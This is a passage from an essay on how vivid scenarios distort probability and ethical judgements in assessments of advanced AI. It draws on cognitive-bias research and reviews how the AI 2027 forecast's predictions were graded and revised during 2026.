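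Scenario writers deliberately include causes and motives. A story in which a price war leads an AI company to skip its safety tests is easier to believe than the bare claim that a company skips its tests. But the story is less likely, because companies also skip tests for other reasons.

A scenario with six steps, each 80% likely, has only a 26% chance of happening in full, but a reader who finds every step convincing may think the ending is about 80% likely. A licensing scheme that depends on six such steps has a 74% chance of failing somewhere, even though no particular failure is likely. Tversky and Kahneman point out that people who judge probability by scenarios rate an outcome that follows from a sequence of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable outcome that can come about in many unlikely ways. In an AI assessment, this would make both a single takeover story and a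 neat safety plan seem more probable than they are, and miscellaneous failures seem less probable.

Tversky and Kahneman accept that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible, but they object to using them as the main way to estimate probabilities. Counting cases is a partial remedy. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argues that errors of this kind disappear when people think in frequencies, as Collins recounts in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*. An assessor who imagines 100 futures, with humans losing control in 12 of them, can see that any loss of control caused by a price war must be among those 12.

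### Imagining outcomes and unpacking them

Imagining an outcome can make it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll asked some people to imagine that Gerald Ford had won and others to imagine that Jimmy Carter had. People thought a candidate was more likely to win if they had imagined him winning.

How easily people can picture an outcome also affects how likely they think it is. In a 1985 experiment by Steven Sherman and colleagues, students read about an invented disease. Those who imagined having familiar symptoms, such as headaches, thought they were more likely to catch it, while those who tried to imagine obscure symptoms, such as an inflamed liver, thought they were less likely to. An AI assessment contains both kinds of outcome. Films have made robot uprisings easy to picture, but few people can clearly picture a society that gradually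 loses its influence over its own institutions.

The political scientist Philip Tetlock, who collected experts' predictions for two decades, tested how working through scenarios affects their judgment. In one exercise, experts considered how Quebec might leave Canada and how the rest of the country might then break up. According to *Mind Wide Open*, a post about the results on the blog Bet On It, the exercise raised the probabilities people gave to events that did not happen. The effect was strongest among specialists of the type Tetlock calls "foxes", who draw on many ideas and take odd possibilities seriously. "Hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea, dismissed the scenarios and so avoided the error.

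Foxes were otherwise the better forecasters. CXO Advisory, summarising Tetlock's book, describes the danger of open-mindedness as confusion in which the probabilities of the alternatives add up to more than 100%. In an invented example, an expert starts with 75% for Canada staying together, 15% for a peaceful separation and 10% for a separation with serious conflict. After reading vivid stories about both kinds of separation, the expert raises those two figures to 30% and 20% but lowers the first only to 70%, so the total is now 120%. Dividing each figure by 1.2 brings the total back to 100%, but Canada's chance of staying together has still fallen from 75% to 58%, even though the expert has learned nothing new about Canada.

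Partition dependence comes from changing the list of scenarios. Here the list stays the same and only the amount of detail changes.

### Evidence that scenarios improve judgement

People are usually too confident. When they give a range they are 90% sure contains the right answer, the answer lies outside it far more than 10% of the time. Paul Schoemaker, a management researcher, reported in 1993 that students who had worked with several scenarios gave wider ranges. Wider ranges are an improvement if the original ones were too narrow, but they can also become too wide. We can tell by checking whether the right answers fall inside the ranges as often as people said they would.

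In a less reassuring field study from 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked experts in transport planning to judge long-range investments using scenarios. After examining a scenario, the experts tended to view an investment more favorably if it was useful in that scenario and less favorably if it wasn't. This is a strong reason to always show assessors more than one scenario.

Better evidence comes from a forecasting tournament that Collins describes in *Better forecasting*. Some participants received training in probabilistic reasoning and others in scenario development, each for less than an hour a year. Collins considers this training a rare exception, because teaching people about their biases usually does little to improve their decisions. The scenario training taught forecasters to explore their assumptions, identify the forces at work and consider the best and worst cases. It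 also taught them to make the probabilities of all the options add up to 100%, which Tetlock's experts had failed to do. This doesn't show which part of the training helped, but it suggests that reading scenarios does less harm than estimating the probability of each one separately afterwards.

Scenarios could also help if they prepared people to change their minds when events surprised them, which experts are reluctant to do. Tetlock calculated how far his experts should have revised their views after a surprise, given the odds they had stated beforehand. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes moved about 59% of that distance and hedgehogs 19%, and that some hedgehogs moved in the opposite direction. If an expert's earlier odds implied a move from 30% to 60%, a typical fox would have stopped at about 48% and a typical hedgehog at about 36%.

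### What nobody has tested about ethical judgements

These studies mostly concern probabilities. An assessor also needs value scores, and there is much less evidence on how scenarios affect those. Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic found in 2007 that people gave about twice as much to charity after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about millions of hungry people. Similarly, a story that follows Irena through her 400 decisions a day might lower the office scenario's score more than a table of the same harms would. A story about a child whom AI cured might raise the score just as unfairly.

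A fairly simple experiment could test how presentation affects scores. Researchers would describe the same future to three groups, each in a different form: a table, a story about someone who gains, or a story about someone who loses. If the average scores differed by 20 points, the choice of main character would matter more than many of the moral disagreements that assessors spend time on. Nobody appears to have run such an experiment on overall verdicts about advanced AI.

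Testing whether scenarios lead to *better* ethical verdicts is harder. A forecast that the Soviet Union would invade Poland in 1983 could be checked against what happened, but no event in 2045 will reveal the correct score for a society without office work. Researchers can check whether people's verdicts are consistent, whether those verdicts stay the same a month later, and whether scenarios help people notice more of those affected, but someone could pass all of these checks and still have a mistaken moral view.

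### How *AI 2027* has fared

The most closely checked AI scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, who wanted it to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, explains that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that working things out in detail yields specific hypotheses, which are valuable even if a particular one is unlikely.

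Many readers took the story as a firm prediction anyway. In November 2025 the authors added a note clarifying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. The most likely year can still have only, say, a 20% chance. Five months after that note, Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026) still called 2027 a "prophesied AGI moment".

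In February 2026, the organisation behind the story graded the story's first nine months. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the actual pace of change with the predicted pace for 15 numerical predictions. The story predicted that the best score on a benchmark of programming tasks would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it rose only to 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Overall, AI Futures Project put progress at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, events that the story places in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would happen about 32 months after publication, in December 2027.

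The overall figure depends on how the predictions are averaged. The authors averaged within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%. Progress on METR's measure of the longest software tasks that AI can complete also had two possible grades. It was 1.04 times the pace of a central path in the authors' forecasting model, but only 0.66 times the pace of the path in their original graph, which contained an error.

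In August 2026, the AI Futures Project raised its grade to between 70% and 90%, and Kokotajlo settled on about 75%. Part of the rise may come from the group dropping some older predictions from its list, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores on which real progress had lagged the scenario most. The group also reported clear misses. It saw no sign that China's government had brought its AI projects together in mid-2026 and made computing power a priority, as happens in the story. Its largest numerical error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in public opinion.

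Then METR estimated that Anthropic, a leading AI company, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast, a speedup that came five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such an early speedup less than a 4% chance. METR's range is wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace, and at the low end the same 80% share would mean that AI makes progress only about 1.2 times as fast. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warn that their modelling may contain errors.

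| Date of grading | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| **February 2026** | About 65% of the predicted pace | 15 predictions, averaged by category |
| **August 2026** | 70–90% | A revised list without some older predictions |
| **November 2026** | Five months ahead | One measure: how much AI speeds up AI research |

All the authors now expect AI that can replace a company's entire research staff to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. In February, Kokotajlo didn't expect even coding to be fully automated until 2029, and Lifland didn't expect it until the early 2030s. An assessment that relied on their dates would therefore have needed redoing within nine months. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such AI in 2027 below 50%. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the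 baseline instead of a possibility.

### Criticisms of the grading

In the spring of 2026, a critic on the blog Second Thoughts objected to the 65% figure. He argued that the most important prediction is "uplift" (how much AI speeds up its own development), and that Kokotajlo and Lifland had graded it at only 17%. They replied that the low grade mainly reflected a change in their estimate of the starting point.

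To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the authors thought that AI already sped up research 1.3 times in April 2025 and predicted a rise to 1.6. They later estimate the current value at 1.35. Measured from 1.3, uplift has risen by 0.05 instead of 0.3, which is 17% of the predicted pace. But if they now think the true starting point was 1.05, it has risen by the predicted 0.3. The critic accepted this explanation and corrected his post. However, the lower starting point also means that the authors had overestimated how far AI had already come.

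The uplift data are also poor. In a randomised trial by METR, programmers took longer on tasks when they could use AI tools from early 2025, but Anthropic's staff estimated in an April 2026 survey that AI made them about four times as fast at coding. In a discussion of the grading, the AI Futures Project wrote, "We really wish we had better estimates of uplift."

Two objections from readers matter more for an ethical assessment. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the grading noted that benchmarks and revenue can be graded rigorously, but not claims about whether an AI system shares human goals, at least until something goes badly wrong. Another reader, writing on Second Thoughts, described *AI 2027* as two stories, with fairly ordinary progress until early 2027 and then an enormous leap. Accurate predictions about the ordinary part do little to confirm the leap. The grades so far concern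 the speed of progress. A moral verdict would mostly depend on whether the "race" ending or the "slowdown" ending is more realistic, which the grades do not show.

Most other forecasters made the opposite error. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most, though AI experts had underestimated it too. So a detailed scenario can mislead people about how likely it is and still be closer to what happens than a cautious guess.

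*What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario that *AI 2027* co-author Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, supports the same conclusion. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that he got it all right, then lists exceptions: the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, not 2024 as he predicted, AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy three years earlier than he predicted, and the wave of AI propaganda he expected did not arrive. This endorsement deserves some caution because the post's author also co-wrote *AI 2027*, and people promoting a new scenario rarely mention old ones that failed.

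### Who writes AI scenarios

Kokotajlo left OpenAI because of concerns about safety, and critics have looked for interests on both sides. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* presents the scenario as a variation on an OpenAI business plan. In the scenario, the government helps the leading company absorb its competitors' staff and computers, which would greatly benefit OpenAI.

The evidence for this reading is weak. The authors wrote that their aim was predictive accuracy. In November 2026 they called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, which no AI company's business plan would need. That call gives them a different interest, since people who want a pause have a reason to portray the danger as close. But during 2025 they had moved their forecasts later, even though this weakened the case for urgency. A record of revising forecasts in both directions is better evidence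 of honesty than a statement of motives.

Company leaders have a reason to exaggerate, and Todd found that they were slightly too optimistic. Things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Superforecasters, who have no AI products to sell, were further off. An author's interests can therefore help identify which claims need checking, but they are a poor guide to how wrong those claims will turn out to be. Todd's comparison covers only the speed of progress, not whether company leaders are equally reliable about safety, where they might have more to hide.

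### Whether publishing a scenario changes the future

A published scenario can help bring about what it describes. For example, two governments might each be ready to start a crash programme to build superintelligence if they think there is more than a 40% chance that the other is doing so. If both begin with an estimate of 30%, and a persuasive story about an arms race raises both estimates to 50%, both will start programmes and the story will come true. A disaster scenario can also frighten governments into regulation that prevents the disaster, and the scenario will later look like a bad forecast.

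*AI 2027* reached people in power. The Croatian news site tportal, in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa*, relays a Guardian report that the American vice-president, J.D. Vance, referred to it indirectly in an interview while discussing the race with China. The same article quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who called it a work of fiction. Vance's reference shows that the scenario got attention, but showing that it changed policy would require evidence that officials acted differently because of it, and no such evidence has come to light.

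The forecast now covers only what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This avoids having to predict how governments will respond, including to the forecast itself. But if governments do slow AI down, nobody will be able to check the forecast properly.

An assessor can reduce the danger by publishing several scenarios together and giving each option a fair share of the good endings. Before publication, the assessor can also ask what a rival government or company would do if it believed the worst scenario in the set.

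### Checking a finished assessment

Someone who has to judge another person's assessment can start with five questions.

1. **Which futures are missing?** In *AI 2027*, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its competitors. The authors later estimated the real lead among American companies at no more than two months. A set in which one company always dominates would miss the problems of a close race, such as the pressure to release systems early.
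2. **Which futures have the most detail?** If the catastrophe fills ten pages and the cures fill one line, the reviewer should cut both to a paragraph, or write the missing nine pages, and have new readers score them.
3. **What is the baseline?** Every probability should come with a statement of what governments and companies do. Even professional forecasters forget this. Until August 2026, the AI Futures Project had not made clear whether its dates allowed for government intervention, and some members had assumed the opposite of what its documents implied.
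4. **Whose interests count?** If the assessment does not say, the reviewer can recalculate the result twice, once for people now alive and once including future generations. In the earlier example, that was enough to reverse the order of fast and slow development.
5. **Has anyone tested the weights?** Dates need a break-even analysis as much as probabilities do. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it fails when superintelligence arrives in 2027, and also bad if it fails when superintelligence takes longer.

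These questions can reveal that an assessment is incomplete, but a reviewer who shares the assessor's assumptions may find nothing wrong with it. A second team should therefore attempt the same assessment without seeing the first team's scenarios or numbers. Forecasters have tried something similar. FutureSearch (2025) contributed to the forecast behind *AI 2027* and predicted that AI would take about three times as long to surpass the best human programmers as the other forecasters expected. If one team expects this to take two years and the other expects six, an assessor who favours an immediate moratorium has to show that the verdict holds on both timelines or explain why one team is wrong.

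The second team should include people with different expectations. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores, so two teams of like-minded forecasters may agree without being right.

Finally, the assessor should fix signposts in advance, meaning observations that would trigger a revision. In the discussion of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one participant said that timelines should become much shorter if METR's measurements were "very obviously" accelerating beyond an exponential trend. This signpost is sensible, but people could argue for months over whether it had been reached. A usable signpost needs a number, a date and a consequence. *AI 2027* provides a number and a date, since at its pace AI would complete three-week programming tasks 80% of the time by the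 end of 2026. The assessor could add the consequence that, if AI reaches this level by then, they will halve the weight of the scenario in which AI has not matched skilled humans by 2045.

That signpost was still distant in May 2026, when METR's highest measurement was 3 hours and 6 minutes. Reaching three 40-hour weeks by the end of the year would take more than five doublings in under eight months. Yet by November, METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research was ahead of the scenario. Signposts can conflict, so the assessor should decide beforehand which one takes priority. A general rule also helps, such as reopening the assessment whenever something happens that it gave less than a 5% chance. The November estimate would have triggered that rule for anyone using the AI Futures Project's model, and they would not have needed to guess in advance what the surprise would be.
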